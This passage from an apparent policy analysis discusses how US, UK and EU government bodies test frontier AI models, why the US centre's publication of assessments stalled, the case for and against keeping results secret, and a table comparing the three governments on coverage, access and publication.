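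The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment more than five weeks after the first reports that the administration had stopped publication. The government has not publicly explained why the centre could publish it. Most likely, the order covered assessments of leading American models but allowed assessments of Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as NIST noted in 2025.

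This explanation does not easily fit the GLM-5.2 assessment, which made public the hacking scores of three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as comparisons. The administration may have objected only to reports mainly about an American model. It may also have relaxed the order after Budd's letter, or approved this assessment as an exception. The order is not public, so these are guesses.

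The centre does not seem to have resumed regular publication after this exception. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the featured news item on the centre's NIST page, although the centre may have published other work elsewhere.

If the explanation is right, the public record is now lopsided. The centre has published where Chinese models fall short but not which weaknesses it found in the American models that many more readers use. Taken together, its reports would mislead readers even if each one were accurate.

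### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model is best for a particular job and which jailbreak works on it. The report could also reveal test questions or classified knowledge, as could publishing the benchmark under Order 14409. Companies may share less about an unreleased model if they expect the government to publish its faults.

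Most of these concerns justify withholding details, but not whole reports. CAISI and UK AISI have both published results without giving criminals much help. CAISI released PortBench scores but not PortBench itself, and UK AISI described how far Mythos Preview got through a network without explaining how to repeat the attack.

Secrecy also removes the easiest way to find mistakes. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and token limits. Outside researchers who read this know not to compare the scores directly. If the scores had stayed inside government, an official might have taken them as proof that a model was weaker than its developer claimed.

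The loss matters more because the public has so little other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because UK AISI publishes its own results. But if the centre reports only to officials, the claim fairly describes the American testing that the American public can see.

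A developer may fix a flaw that testers report privately, which is a good reason to delay publication until the fix is ready. But private reporting does not help the public judge whether the testers looked in the right places. A reasonable rule would be to publish the model version, the dates, the kind of access and the overall scores at launch, and to withhold details of an attack for up to 90 days. Independent assessors like those Liu proposes for the NSA's benchmark could check whatever must stay classified.

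### The US, UK and EU against the six tests

None of the three governments publishes a list of major releases showing which ones it examined and for how long. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of releases each government examined, and the evidence on how long examinations lasted comes from scattered remarks by developers. The EU column has the fewest entries, partly because the Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

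| Test | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Share unknown; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Share unknown; reportedly received every major model before launch until Mythos 5.1 | Unknown; no announced evaluation under the AI Act |
| **Days before release** | Actual number unknown; up to 30 under the voluntary review | Usually unknown; less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown; its right to test before release is unsettled |
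| **Depth of access** | Often versions with reduced safeguards; full weights for open models | Versions with reduced safeguards and some non-public tools | The law allows access to weights; actual use unknown |
| **Repeating developers' results** | Yes, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2; unknown for closed American models | Unknown; it has published results from its own tests | Unknown |
| **Publication** | Chinese models in detail; reports on leading American models reportedly stopped in June 2026 | Yes, including Mythos Preview within a week; full extent unknown | Unknown |
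| **Effect on the product or release** | OpenAI fixed two flaws within a day; little apparent influence on the Fable 5 ban | Helped OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards; no known delay to a launch | Unknown; the Commission has demanded information but announced no order to change a model |
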